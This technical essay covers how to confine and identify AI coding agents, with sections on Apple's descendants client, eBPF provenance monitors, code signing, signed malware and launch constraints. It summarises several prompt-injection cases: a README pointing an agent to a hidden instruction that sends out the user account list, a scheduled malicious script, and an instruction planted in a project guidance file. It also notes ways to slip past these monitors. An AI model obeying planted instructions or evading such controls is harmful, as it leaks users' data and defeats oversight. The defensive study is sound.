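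Unlike an ordinary client, the new descendants client doesn't have to run as the administrator or get the user's approval for access to all files. In *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*, a thread in Apple's developer forums, an Apple security engineer explains that ordinary clients cross user boundaries and can see everybody's file operations. If Alice creates a descendants client, she never sees Bob's operations, and she can block only processes that she could already kill or suspend. The client still needs the entitlement com.apple.developer.endpoint-security.client, a permission in the program's code signature. Apple decides which developers may use this entitlement, so a developer needs Apple's approval to distribute an agent launcher that uses the function.

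The engineer says that agents are the primary use Apple envisions, because they are non-deterministic and vulnerable to prompt injection. He describes the function as a way to create "dynamic sandboxes". Endpoint Security normally sets a deadline for responding to an auth event, since a delay could block a critical system service. No such service can be a descendant of Alice's program, so a descendants client may lengthen its deadlines. This leaves time to ask a person whether to allow an agent's operation.

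On the laptop, planner or a helper above coder would have to create this client. The broker could not, because coder does not descend from it. The client could send the broker the audit token of each program that loads in the subtree, and the broker would compare it with the token in a request. This extends the launch method from a single suspended child to everything that child starts, but it also requires the broker to trust the client.

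According to Apple's reference page, a client can mute a process to suppress its events, but the call returns an error if the process is outside the subtree. A client could therefore also use muting to check whether a process is in scope. However, Apple does not offer muting as a test of descent, and a product that used it as one would depend on a side effect.

In *Is there some tutorial for the new `es_new_descendants_client` function?*, a developer objects that their application asks launchd to open other applications, so those applications would not be its descendants. Kevin Elliott, an engineer in Apple's developer support, confirms that the client follows the caller's own process subtree. He adds that starting an application directly with fork and exec basically works, though Apple doesn't encourage it. He too calls constraining AI agents the most obvious use, and he expects most developers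 to put the client in a small agent or helper tool rather than in the middle of a large application.

His suggestion helps planner, which can choose how to start coder, but it doesn't help when coder sends launchd a request to open something. The client may be able to block the command that coder would use for the request, but a program can also send the request without starting another program. Apple's reference page says that the client receives an event when a descendant "submits the event or instigates it", but does not define "instigates". A developer in Apple's forum asked whether the word covers work that launchd or an XPC service performs on a descendant's behalf. Without a documented answer, planner has to treat such work as out of scope.

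The function is now in the released version of macOS. Apple lists it as available from 27.0, and a developer reports that the development kit on a Mac running 27.0.1 declares it. In other posts from the autumn of 2026, developers ask Apple for guarantees missing from the reference page about whether a descendant stays in scope after launchd adopts it, whether a child's creation event always arrives before its parent's exit event, and what happens when the client dies.

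One developer's tests on macOS 27.0 provide partial evidence. The descendants clients observed the subtree that the developer created. Two clients that monitored each other could handle the loss of either one, but when the developer killed both, every known process in the workload survived. In a series of 200 trials, a surviving process could load a new program after both clients were gone, even with the setting that denies an operation when a client misses its deadline. The tests ran in a virtual machine with System Integrity Protection off, so they don't establish how a normally protected Mac behaves. They are still a reason for planner to treat the controls as in effect only while a client is running, and to make the broker refuse requests once planner loses contact with that client.

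Missing events have different consequences for the broker and for a program that must stop every descendant. Suppose planner keeps a list, adding a process when a listed process creates it and removing it when it exits. If planner misses the interpreter's creation, the broker refuses a legitimate descendant, which is inconvenient but safe. A program that waits for the list to empty could make a worse mistake by declaring the agent stopped while the interpreter is still running. If planner misses an exit, the program waits forever, and the broker keeps an old identity that it must never match to a new process.

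### Connecting a prompt to an action

The broker can use descent to determine where a process came from, but planner may also need to determine whether coder caused an action. For example, if coder writes a script and the scheduler runs it, the resulting process has no ancestor in planner's tree, even though coder determined what it did.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to connect an agent's exchanges with its language model to the actions that follow. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small verified programs inside the kernel. It reads messages to and from the model where the encryption library handles them unencrypted, so the agent needs no modification. It also records process creations, program loads, file openings and network connections.

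AgentSight combines three clues. It uses process lineage to connect an action to the agent, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and compares file names, addresses and commands in the response with the arguments of system calls. For example, if the response contains a file name and a child of the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, all three clues are present. A second language model then reads the combined trace and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

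In one test, an agent had to download and build a program whose README led it to a page with a hidden instruction. The agent read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated goal. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks, each run three times, by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%.

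Everything in the test happened within the agent's process tree and close in time to the model's responses. Zheng and colleagues filter out events from other processes because a computer produces far too many to examine, so their analysis never includes the scheduled script. Removing the filter would not be enough to link the script to the agent, since the longest time window is half a second, far shorter than an hour, and the scheduler does not descend from the agent.

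### Marks that travel through files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this gap by marking files as well as processes. Their monitor also uses eBPF. It starts with a mark on the agent and applies four rules:

1. **Creation.** A new process inherits its creator's mark. A process keeps its mark when it loads another program.
2. **Writing.** When a marked process successfully writes to a regular file, the file receives the mark. The mark belongs to the inode, the kernel's record of the file apart from its name, so renaming the file does not remove it.
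3. **Reading.** When an unmarked process successfully reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
4. **Exit.** When a marked child exits, its parent receives the mark.

A reader can follow their experiment by hand. Process 1001 is the agent, and F is a temporary file that its script writes. Process 1005 is a monitoring script that the agent did not start.

| Event | Rule | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
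| Monitoring begins | Initial condition | 1001 |
| 1001 starts a script as process 1002 | Creation | 1002 |
| 1002 writes F | Writing | F |
| 1002 starts the command mv as process 1003 | Creation | 1003 |
| 1003 renames F | The inode keeps its mark | None |
| 1005 starts the command cat as process 1004 | Creation, but 1005 has no mark | None |
| 1004 reads F under its new name | Reading | 1004 |
| 1004 exits | Exit | 1005 |

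A descent check would stop at process 1003, because 1004 and 1005 belong to another tree. But the marks continue through the file, so if 1005 then writes to a log, the log receives a mark too.

Cui and colleagues express the rules as an operation on a row vector τ, which has a 1 for each marked process or file and a 0 for everything else. For each event, a matrix *C* has a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. The new state is

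τ(*t*+1) = τ(*t*) ∨ (τ(*t*) ⊗ *C*(*t*)),

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with AND and OR in place of multiplication and addition, and ∨ is OR applied to each entry. Take the order 1001, 1002, F, 1004. Before the read, τ is (1, 1, 1, 0). The read has F as its source and 1004 as its destination, so *C* has its 1 in the third row and fourth column, and the product is (0, 0, 0, 1). Combining this with τ gives (1, 1, 1, 1). If F had not been marked, the product would have been all zeros. The formula never turns a 1 back into a 0, which means that marks can only accumulate while the objects that carry them exist.

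The monitor can store its marks in a table keyed by process number or attach them to the kernel's own record of the process or file. The table works on older kernels, but its entries must be explicitly removed when processes exit, or a new process that reuses a number could get the old mark. When a mark is attached to a kernel record, the kernel discards the two together.

Cui and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times with each storage method on each of two machines, one with an x86-64 processor and the other with an ARM64. Every expected behaviour appeared in all 120 runs. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, did not connect the agent to the independent reader. In another part of the evaluation, a polling service read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and the monitor still connected the service to the agent.

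These results show that the rules work repeatably on a scenario built to test them. The researchers knew the correct chain in advance and checked the graphs for it, so the results do not measure a detection rate. In a separate test that repeated process and file operations 1,000 times, the average slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5%. The lower figure comes from the x86-64 machine and has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

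The monitor also does not follow data through pipes, local sockets, shared memory or memory-mapped files. The broker receives requests over a local socket, so a request relayed from coder to another program would not pass on a mark. Marks on files disappear after a restart or when the kernel drops its record of the inode to free memory, so an hourly job may run after its script has lost the mark.

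### Labels for individual prompts

A mark in Agent-Warden connects a file to an agent, but an agent may handle hundreds of prompts in a day. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single mark with a numbered label for each independent prompt. Its monitor detects the prompt inside the encryption library and gives the sending thread a new label. Child processes inherit the label. A file gets the label when a labelled process writes to it, and passes the label to any process that later opens or executes it. AgentLoupe also passes labels through network sockets, which Agent-Warden does not follow.

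Bao and colleagues tested the scheduled-job case. An agent, acting on a malicious request, wrote a script and a system scheduler entry to run it. The scheduler later ran the script, which opened a network connection. The script had carried a label since the agent wrote it, and the scheduler's process acquired that label when it opened the script. The monitor recorded 165 log entries and traced the network activity to the malicious request.

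In their other case, one agent session put a harmful instruction in a file that agents read for guidance about a project. A later session read the file and followed the instruction when its user made an ordinary request. The sessions had separate process trees, but the file's label connected them. An agent that planner started could be influenced in the same way and still pass every test of descent.

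The cost was higher than AgentSight's on two of the three tasks. Bao and colleagues measured each task five times with Claude Code, a coding agent, and reported the average slowdown relative to running without a monitor:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label propagation | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
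| Compiling a program | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Passing labels between processes and files accounts for most of AgentLoupe's extra time, particularly in compilation, which makes many system calls. Monitoring cannot have made compilation faster, so the negative figure shows that differences of a fraction of a percentage point are within the variation between runs.

### How far labels spread

Labels can spread until they no longer distinguish anything. If coder edits the developer's shell configuration file, every terminal opened afterwards reads that file. Each terminal acquires the label, and so do the programs the developer starts from it. Coder may have influenced all of them, but most of what they do is the developer's own work. Information-flow researchers call this problem dependency explosion.

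Agent-Warden's exit rule makes the problem worse. It marks a parent even if the parent never uses the child's output, which Cui and colleagues accept to keep track of short-lived helpers. They also acknowledge that after a child is adopted, the rule may refer to a subreaper such as systemd instead of the original creator. Under their formula, a marked systemd would pass the mark to every service it started from then on.

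AgentLoupe limits how labels spread. An independent prompt gets a new label linked to the old one, so the two chains remain separate but an investigator can still see the influence. An older label can't replace a newer one, and a label from one session can't take over another. The user can also make labels expire or exclude particular files. Expiry reduces clutter, but an attacker can escape the trace by waiting until the label expires. A process acquires a label as soon as it opens a file, whereas Agent-Warden requires a successful read.

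Bao and colleagues claim in their introduction that the method gives complete coverage and definitive associations. In their closing discussion, however, they acknowledge that they have not measured how often the monitor adds a false connection or misses a real one, and that dependency explosion remains a risk. Two successful cases are not enough to estimate those rates. Measuring them would require many workloads in which the researchers already know which actions each prompt caused.

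The broker should therefore not release the deployment key just because a sender carries coder's label. In Agent-Warden's experiment, the unrelated cat command acquired a mark by reading one file, and its parent acquired one when cat exited. Neither process should receive a credential meant for the agent. If a process outside planner's tree carries a label, the broker would do better to treat it as a reason to refuse the request or ask the developer about it. The broker should still base any decision to grant a request on descent.

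## What a code signature proves about a running process

Descent from planner doesn't determine which program a process runs. For that the broker needs premise 3, that the sender runs the code that coder's publisher signed. A signature covers a file, however, and the request for the deployment key comes from a process. The broker therefore needs three facts:

- The publisher signed a particular file.
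- The process started from that file.
- The process still runs only the code in that file.

Verifying a signature establishes only that the publisher signed the file. For the other two facts the broker depends on the operating system.

### How Apple signs a program

A publisher could sign a single hash of the whole program, but the kernel would then have to read the whole file before starting it. Apple's scheme lets the kernel check a program piece by piece. Apple's *TN3126*, a technical note for developers, describes the structure. The signing tool works as follows:

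1. It divides the program into pages *P*₀, *P*₁, and so on, which are 4 KiB each in Apple's example.
2. It hashes each page, so that *h*ᵢ = H(*P*ᵢ).
3. It lists the page hashes in a data structure called the code directory, *D*, and adds hashes of other items, such as the program's resources.
4. It hashes the code directory. The result, *c* = H(*D*), is the code directory hash, or cdhash.
5. It signs the code directory with the publisher's private key and attaches the publisher's certificate, along with those of the authorities above it.

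A 40 MiB program has 10,240 pages of 4 KiB each. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the list of page hashes takes 320 KiB, less than 1% of the program's size. At launch the kernel can check the signature by hashing this list without reading the whole program. If the process later needs page 6,000, the kernel can read that page, hash it and compare the result with *h*₆₀₀₀. Someone who altered the page would also have to alter its entry in the list, which would change the cdhash and invalidate the signature. *All About Code Signing*, an independent account based mostly on the open-source version of Apple's Security framework, describes the same arrangement.

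The code directory also includes a hash of the program's entitlements, so adding an entitlement to a signed program breaks the signature. A program built for both Intel and Apple processors has a separate code directory for each, so a broker that stores cdhashes needs one for each processor type it expects.

The certificates usually form a chain of three. In the example in Apple's *TN3161*, the Developer ID Certification Authority issues the developer's certificate, and the Apple Root CA, which is the trust anchor, issues the authority's certificate. The developer's certificate contains the team identifier that Apple assigned to the developer's account.

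Apple's command-line tool reports a correctly signed program as "valid on disk". Apple warns developers not to read too much into that result, which means that the expected files are present and unmodified, no files have been added, and the certificate passes a basic trust check. The program may still be unsuitable for a particular Mac, and none of these checks covers what the program does.

### Recognising coder after an update

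Every new release of coder has a new cdhash. To treat different releases as the same program, macOS uses a designated requirement, which is a condition that every genuine release should satisfy. For coder, the requirement might combine three tests:

- The certificate chain ends at an Apple root.
- The program's identifier is com.example.coder.
- The team identifier in the certificate belongs to coder's publisher.

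The broker needs all three. Any developer can give their own program the identifier com.example.coder, so checking the identifier alone would admit an imitation. Checking the team identifier alone would admit the publisher's other programs.

### Why the file's path can mislead

Suppose planner starts coder 1.4 as process 4212, and five minutes later an updater puts version 1.5 at the same path. Process 4212 continues to run version 1.4, because the kernel keeps a reference to the file it loaded and doesn't look up the path again. If the broker gets the process's path and verifies the file there, it finds a valid signature on version 1.5 and wrongly concludes that process 4212 is running that version.

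The mistake can also help an attacker. If an altered program starts and a genuine copy of coder then replaces it on disk, the broker's check succeeds even though the process is running the altered program. Both errors come from assuming that a path still leads to the file the process started from. The assumption can also fail with containers, because one path can lead to different files inside and outside the container.

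The broker can avoid the error by querying the kernel about the process. The macOS programming interfaces distinguish code on disk from running code. The broker can pass the sender's audit token to the system, get a reference to the running program and check whether that program meets the designated requirement. The token changes when a process loads another program, so the result can't apply to a program that the sender loaded later.

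On Linux, each process's directory under /proc contains a link named *exe*. Opening it gives the file that the process loaded, even if somebody has since renamed or deleted that file. The broker needs permission to open the link because coder runs under another account. The broker must also confirm afterwards that the process still exists, for the same reason as in SPIRE's lookups. The link identifies only the main program file, not the libraries that the process loaded with it.

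Windows normally blocks writes to a running program's file but often allows the file to be renamed, so a path obtained from a Windows process can also go out of date.

### Code that arrives after launch

Even if the broker correctly identifies the file, the process may be running code that didn't come from that file. It may have loaded a plug-in or library, or generated machine code in memory, as a just-in-time (JIT) compiler does. Another process with debugging rights may have written into its memory. Hashing the main file at launch detects none of these changes.

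Apple's page hashes also cover changes to the file on disk between launch and when the kernel reads a page. However, Apple notes that macOS does not always check pages as it reads them. The hardened runtime, a set of restrictions that a publisher can turn on when signing, enables this checking by default. It also restricts debugging and the creation of unsigned executable memory. Its library validation limits the process to libraries signed by Apple or by the same team.

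If coder's publisher turns on the hardened runtime without exceptions, the broker can reasonably believe that the process still runs only signed code. Exceptions are entitlements, so the broker has to inspect those as well as the signature. One entitlement permits JIT compilation, another turns off library validation, and a third, get-task-allow, lets a debugger attach to the process and change its code. Apple's development tools add get-task-allow to test builds and remove it from releases.

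Some publishers evidently ship software with get-task-allow anyway. Attigah and Igbe (2026), in *MALET & Katalina*, collected 44,804 malicious macOS programs and 44,457 that no antivirus engine had flagged. They found get-task-allow in 1,421 of the malicious programs (3.2%) and 592 of the undetected ones (1.3%). The undetected group may include some malware, but most of it appears to be ordinary software, so a valid signature on an ordinary program doesn't guarantee that its memory is protected.

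The JIT entitlement, by contrast, is more common in the undetected programs (14.2%) than in the malicious ones (0.8%), because browsers, emulators and similar software need it. An agent written in JavaScript will probably need it too, since the common JavaScript runtimes compile code as they run. The kernel can check the runtime's own pages, but it has no signed hash for the machine code the runtime generates. The check also excludes scripts, because an interpreter's signature does not cover the files the interpreter reads.

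### Windows: a signature format and a separate policy

Authenticode is Microsoft's signature format for programs. The publisher signs a hash of the file that excludes the few fields signing changes. *Combating the Effects of Cyber-Psychosis* (2025), which compares several systems for signing digital objects, notes that the file also contains the certificate chain. The publisher can add page hashes, but the format doesn't require them.

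Windows runs unsigned applications unless another component blocks them. An Authenticode signature matters only when an installer, an antivirus product or another program verifies it, so the time of the check depends on which program performs it.

With App Control for Business, an administrator writes a policy that allows programs by exact hash, by publisher, or by publisher together with a file name and minimum version. Windows enforces the policy when it loads a program or library and refuses files that don't satisfy it. This gives fairly strong evidence that a process started from an allowed file, and it also covers libraries loaded later.

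The policy shows that every running program is allowed, but not which one sent the request, so the broker still has to identify the program. The policy also does not cover code that a process generates or receives in memory. On Windows, planner could launch coder with Arbitrary Code Guard, a setting that prevents a process from creating or changing executable memory, but coder would not work under it if it relies on JIT compilation.

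### Linux: several mechanisms and no default

On most Linux distributions, the package manager verifies a package's signature at installation. The signature covers the package, but the files inside, including the executables, tend to be unsigned, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*. After the package manager unpacks coder, the kernel has no signature to check the program against unless somebody has set up another mechanism.

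The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can measure files and appraise them. In measurement, it hashes a file when a process loads it as a program or library and adds the hash to a log. The program runs whatever the hash is, so someone has to check the log to detect a changed file. Hardware can sign a summary of the log for a remote verifier. In appraisal, IMA checks the file against a signature stored alongside it and can refuse to load a file that doesn't match. The administrator sets the policy for which files IMA measures or appraises.

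IMA traditionally hashes the whole file before use. The Linux kernel's developer documentation page, also titled *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, describes how a hostile storage device could exploit this. The kernel does not keep the whole program in memory and may read some pages again later. The device could return the correct contents while IMA computes the hash and different contents when the process needs a page. The process would then run bytes that IMA never hashed. Checking each page as the kernel reads it avoids relying on the device to return the same data twice.

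The facility fs-verity does this for individual files. Debian's *fsverity.rst*, a copy of the kernel's own documentation, explains that it builds a Merkle tree, in which hashes of the file's blocks are themselves grouped into blocks and hashed until one remains. For a 40 MiB program, the tree is small enough to work out by hand:

| Level | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| File | 10,240 blocks of 4 KiB | 40 MiB |
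| First level of hashes | 10,240 hashes of 32 bytes | 320 KiB, or 80 blocks |
| Second level of hashes | 80 hashes of 32 bytes | 2,560 bytes, padded to one block |
| Root | Hash of that one block | 32 bytes |

To check one page, the kernel needs the page, one of the 80 blocks of hashes and the single block above them. Apple's list has only one level, so the kernel must hash all 320 KiB of it to check it against the signature, whereas with the tree it verifies only the part it uses. A program can also get the file's digest from the kernel in the same short time regardless of the file's size. The digest combines the root hash with details such as the file size.

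Enabling fs-verity on a file makes its contents read-only, and any read that fails verification returns an error. Someone can still rename or delete the file and put another at its path, so a broker that checks by path can make the same mistake as before. fs-verity also does not establish who wrote the file. Debian's document describes the protection from fs-verity alone as integrity against accidental corruption. A trusted program or part of the kernel, such as IMA, has to compare the file's digest with one that the publisher signed.

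Integrity Policy Enforcement can make that comparison. An administrator writes rules such as "allow execution if the file has this fs-verity digest" or "allow execution if the file has a valid built-in signature". The kernel applies them when a process loads a program, maps a file as executable code or makes existing memory executable. Generated code is not backed by a file, so no file-based rule can match it. A policy that denies execution by default therefore blocks JIT-compiled code, which is safe but would stop many agents from running.

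The Linux kernel documentation recommends the mechanism for devices with a fixed purpose, such as a network firewall, and describes it as a long way from general-purpose use. It is poorly suited to a developer who installs new packages every day. On the example laptop, it would be more realistic to enable fs-verity only on coder and have the broker check its digest through the sender's *exe* link.

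The table compares when each mechanism checks a program.

| Mechanism | When the check happens | Can it refuse the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux package signature | Installation | Yes, but only the installation |
| Apple code signature | Program load; also as pages are read, under the hardened runtime | Yes |
| Authenticode alone | Whenever another program verifies the file | Only if that program enforces the result |
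| App Control for Business | Load of a program or library | Yes |
| IMA measurement | Load of a program or library | No |
| IMA appraisal | Load of a program or library | Yes |
| fs-verity | As pages are read | Yes, if a page doesn't match the file's digest |
| Integrity Policy Enforcement | Program load, and when memory becomes executable | Yes |

### Certificates in the wrong hands

All these mechanisms assume that the publisher's signature identifies the publisher, but criminals have long been able to get around that. *Certified malware* and *Certified PUP* examined abuse of Windows code signing. A later study, *Issued for Abuse* (2018), measured the underground trade in certificates using signed malware from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines.

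Microsoft disrupted a recent version of this business in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), a group it calls Fox Tempest charged other criminals thousands of dollars to sign their malware. The group obtained certificates from Microsoft's own signing service, very likely with stolen identities of people in the United States and Canada. Its customers signed programs that imitated Microsoft Teams and other familiar software, and some used them to install ransomware. Microsoft revoked more than a thousand certificates. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the operators kept adapting as the company closed accounts and revoked certificates, and that in February 2026 they moved to virtual machines hosted by another company.

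Each of these certificates was valid for only 72 hours, far less than the new limit set by the industry's main recent reform. *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) of the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and software companies set common rules, cut the maximum lifetime of publicly trusted code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days. The new limit applies to certificates issued from March 1, 2026. Apple issues its developers' certificates under its own root, and the example in its technical note was valid for five years.

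Encryption Consulting, a company that advises on managing keys and certificates, explains the reform by pointing out that under the old limit, a stolen key could remain trusted for 39 months unless somebody noticed. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to sign new programs, but it doesn't necessarily reduce how long those programs pass verification. Authenticode lets a publisher attach a timestamp showing that the certificate was valid at signing, and verifiers then continue to accept the signature after the certificate expires. Honest publishers need timestamps because their programs would otherwise stop verifying when their certificates expired, but timestamped malware signed during a 72-hour certificate's life can also pass until somebody revokes the certificate. The limit also doesn't stop a certificate authority from issuing a certificate to an impostor.

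### How common signed malware is, and how slow revocation is

Attigah and Igbe provide the best recent figures for macOS. They combined programs flagged by at least five antivirus engines on VirusTotal with samples from VirusShare, a public malware archive. Of the 44,804 malicious programs, 41,655 (93.0%) were unsigned, 280 had self-signed certificates, and 2,869 (6.4%) had certificates from a recognised authority. When the researchers checked, 816 of those 2,869 programs (28.4%) had revoked certificates.

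Requiring a valid signature would therefore exclude most of the malware in the collection. But 6.4% is an uncertain estimate for malware in general. Two families account for 59% of the samples, so the percentages largely reflect how those families' authors worked. The collection also omits programs that fewer than five engines had flagged when the researchers gathered it, so signed malware is more likely to be missing if a signature helps malware avoid detection.

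Attigah and Igbe also measured the time from the issue of a certificate to its revocation, for 857 revoked certificates:

| Measure | Days from issue to revocation |
|---|---|
| Median | 1 |
| Mean | 161 |
| 90th percentile | 576 |
| Longest | 4,367 |

These intervals begin when the certificate was issued, and the malware may have appeared much later, so they don't measure how quickly Apple reacted to it. The median may also be misleadingly low, because an authority can backdate a revocation so that verifiers reject signatures made before the abuse was discovered. The recorded interval is then shorter than the time the certificate actually worked.

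Apple can take years to revoke a certificate used to sign malware. The longest-lived certificate dated from February 2013. A malicious program signed with it appeared on VirusTotal in May 2015, and the certificate was revoked 3,537 days later, in January 2025. In another case, malware linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group appeared on VirusTotal in September 2023, and Apple revoked its certificate in December 2024. No antivirus engine flagged that program until a week after the revocation, so closer cooperation with antivirus companies would not have helped, although Attigah and Igbe regard the delay as room for faster revocation.

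Apple also scans programs for malware before distribution, a process called notarization, and issues a ticket listing the cdhashes of the code it has checked. One program that steals passwords received its ticket on July 15, 2025 and appeared on VirusTotal on August 26. Apple revoked the certificate about twelve hours later, but by then the malware had been notarized and correctly signed for six weeks.

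### Old releases

Publishers can also sign dangerous programs in good faith and discover the flaws later. Releases of Native Access with the flawed client check, for example, still carry their publisher's signature. A designated requirement that names only the program and the team accepts both the old release and the new one.

Revoking the certificate is a poor remedy for this because a publisher often signs many releases and products with the same one, and revoking it could disable all of them. Publishers therefore have good reason not to revoke it and to hope that users install the update.

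### What the broker can require

The broker's designer can add conditions that make a valid signature harder to misuse. They address different weaknesses, and some have substantial costs.

**Signing keys stored in hardware** are harder to steal. SignMyCode's *460 Day Code Signing Certificate Validity* describes the industry's earlier move from plain key files to USB tokens and hardware security modules, which sign data without revealing the key. On Apple's platforms, a developer can keep the key on a smart card or let Apple hold it, but by default it is stored in the keychain on the developer's Mac. Even with hardware storage, an intruder on the publisher's build machine can request a signature on a malicious program. Hardware storage also wouldn't have stopped Fox Tempest, whose operators signed files with certificates issued to them under false names.

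Transparency logs make misuse visible. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how to use Sigstore, an open-source signing system, for agents. An automated build proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a certificate valid for minutes. The build signs an agent card, a document that describes the agent to other agents, records the signature in a public append-only log, and then discards the private key. A verifier checks the signature, the log entry, and whether the certificate names the expected source repository and build process.

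A publisher that monitors the log can discover signatures it didn't make, but the log doesn't help if nobody monitors it. If an attacker has altered the source code or the build process, the log will accurately record a malicious build. The log covers how the agent card was built, while Red Hat's developers use SPIRE separately to identify the workload that presents it.

Their software also has a weakness that a broker should not copy. Even when it enforces the check, it treats cards with no Sigstore data as old cards and accepts them, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a signed card can therefore supply an unsigned one. The fix is to require a signature from every publisher that has begun to sign.

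**A minimum version** excludes old releases with known flaws without tying the broker to one release. The version number has to come from signed content, which on macOS can be the program's information file, because the code directory includes its hash. The broker also has to store the minimum where an attacker can't reset it. Integrity Policy Enforcement has a similar problem with its own policies, because the kernel won't replace a policy with an older one while the machine is running, but the required version returns to 0.0.0 at every restart. An attacker could then install an older, weaker policy that still has a valid signature, so the Linux kernel documentation advises administrators to install the current policy as soon as possible after startup.

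**Pinning an exact hash** is the strictest condition. The broker stores the cdhash of the approved release of coder, or its fs-verity digest on Linux, and accepts nothing else. Someone who steals the publisher's key can sign a new program but can't give it the same hash, and old releases don't match either, so the broker no longer depends on anyone revoking a certificate in time. However, somebody has to approve a new hash for every update, and until they do, the broker rejects the new version even if it is legitimate. Whoever approves the hash also needs a sound reason to trust that release, because the broker will accept a malicious version if its hash is approved.

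Pinning is a reasonable choice for a deployment key because the broker has only a few programs to recognise, and refusing one by mistake does less harm than leaking the key. The broker should take the hash from the running process. On macOS, it should also confirm that the hardened runtime is on and that the entitlements contain no exception the broker hasn't approved.

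## Rules that tie a child process to its parent

The broker has to check both descent and code identity, since either check alone can accept the wrong process. It also needs a rule for each step of descent to decide how much of planner's authority should reach a process several steps below planner.

### The induction

Let A(*p*) be the set of secrets that the broker will release to process occurrence *p*. The argument is an induction along the chain of starts:

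- Base case: the policy sets A(planner) for the one occurrence of planner that the broker has registered.
- Inductive step: suppose that *p* starts *c*. If the policy has a rule for this pair of programs, and *c*'s code meets the requirement in the rule, then A(*c*) = A(*p*) ∩ *G*, where *G* is the set of secrets that the rule lets *p* pass on. Otherwise A(*c*) is empty.

After *n* steps,

A(*p*ₙ) = A(planner) ∩ *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ.

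An intersection can't add anything, so a descendant can get a secret only if planner and every process in between could have it too. Suppose the broker holds a token for reading the source code, a token for changing it, and the deployment key. Planner may have all three and pass them to coder, but coder may pass only the reading token to Python. Process 4230 can then get only the reading token.

"Starts" includes exec here, because a process that replaces its program becomes a new process occurrence.

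The induction is valid, so anyone who doubts its conclusion has to doubt the base case or one of the steps. Each step depends on two facts the kernel can supply, that *p* started *c* and that *c* runs the approved code. It also depends on a judgement that *p* will start such a child only for purposes the policy's author would accept. The choice of *G* expresses that judgement, and the kernel cannot check whether it is right.

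### Walking from the sender to planner

The broker can apply the induction backwards when a request arrives:

```
secrets_allowed(sender):
    p = sender                             # kernel: who sent the message
    allowed = all secrets the broker holds # policy
    while p is not the registered planner: # kernel: which occurrence p is
        q = starter(p)                     # kernel: who created p or

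#   loaded its program
        if q is unknown: return nothing
        rule = find_rule(code(q), code(p)) # kernel: both code identities

# policy: the rule
        if there is no rule: return nothing
        allowed = allowed ∩ rule.G         # policy
        p = q
    if code(p) fails planner's requirement:  # kernel: code; policy: requirement
        return nothing
    if sender has exited or changed program: # kernel
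        return nothing
    return allowed ∩ A(planner)            # policy
```

For a request from the interpreter, the walk has two steps if planner and coder each start their child with a single spawn call:

| Position | Fact from the kernel | Decision from policy | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process 4230 | It sent the message and runs Python | The broker holds three secrets | All three |
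| From 4230 to 4212 | Process 4212 created it while running coder | Coder may pass the reading token to Python | Reading token |
| From 4212 to 4100 | Process 4100 created it while running planner | Planner may pass all three to an approved coder | Reading token |
| Process 4100 | It is the registered occurrence and runs approved code | Planner may have all three | Reading token |

When fork and exec are separate calls, each child briefly runs a copy of its parent's program, which adds a step to the walk. The rule for an unchanged copy can pass on everything from the parent to the child.

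The function *starter* must return the original creator, not the current parent, so the broker may need a record made before the creator exited. The deployed systems below avoid some of this work by checking a link at launch or by attaching the result to a process or file.

### Apple's launch constraints

On macOS, a publisher can sign conditions called launch constraints into a program. Apple's *Defining launch environment and library constraints* describes three kinds, which apply to the program itself, its parent and its responsible process. When a process tries to start the program with execve or posix_spawn, the system checks all three and refuses the launch if any fails. A constraint can specify a cdhash, a team identifier, a signing identifier or an entitlement, among other properties.

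In *Protect your Mac app with environment constraints*, a talk for Apple's developer conference, Kendall-Kuppe (2023) explains that checking the parent matters because it controls nearly all of the child's input and can limit the child's access to system resources. The parent can therefore make the child load unexpected code or run unexpected features. He demonstrates this with a helper tool that can change an app's iCloud data when it gets a particular command-line argument. At first, anyone can run the helper from a terminal with that argument. After he adds a parent constraint naming the app, the app can still start the helper, but launching it from the terminal fails and produces a crash report.

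Constraints can form a chain. In another of Kendall-Kuppe's examples, an app starts a first helper, which starts a second. The second helper's constraints require the first helper as its parent and the app as its responsible process. If the first helper's constraints require the app as its parent, each launch depends on the one before it, as in the induction. Mozilla's *Adopt macOS Launch Environment and Library Constraints* proposes the same kind of constraint for Firefox, so that only the browser process could launch its child processes.

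A parent constraint on coder would stop other code in the developer's account from starting coder directly. It would not replace the broker's check, because the constraint specifies a program, not a specific running process. Someone could start a second copy of planner and use it to start coder. They could also still manually start an older release of coder that was signed before the publisher added the constraint.

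The conditions are in the child's signature, so planner's developer can't impose them on another company's agent. Apple's LightweightCodeRequirements framework lets a parent check its child instead, with separate kinds of requirement for files on disk, running processes and launches. The parent can use a launch requirement to specify what the child's code must satisfy.

Kendall-Kuppe stresses that constraints are optional, and macOS enforces launch constraints only from version 13.3. Turning off System Integrity Protection, which stops even an administrator from changing protected parts of the system, also disables them, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Why launch constraints can crash apps* (2024). The macOS security blog theevilbit explains that Apple instead assigns each system program a constraint category in the trust cache, a list of system programs and their hashes.

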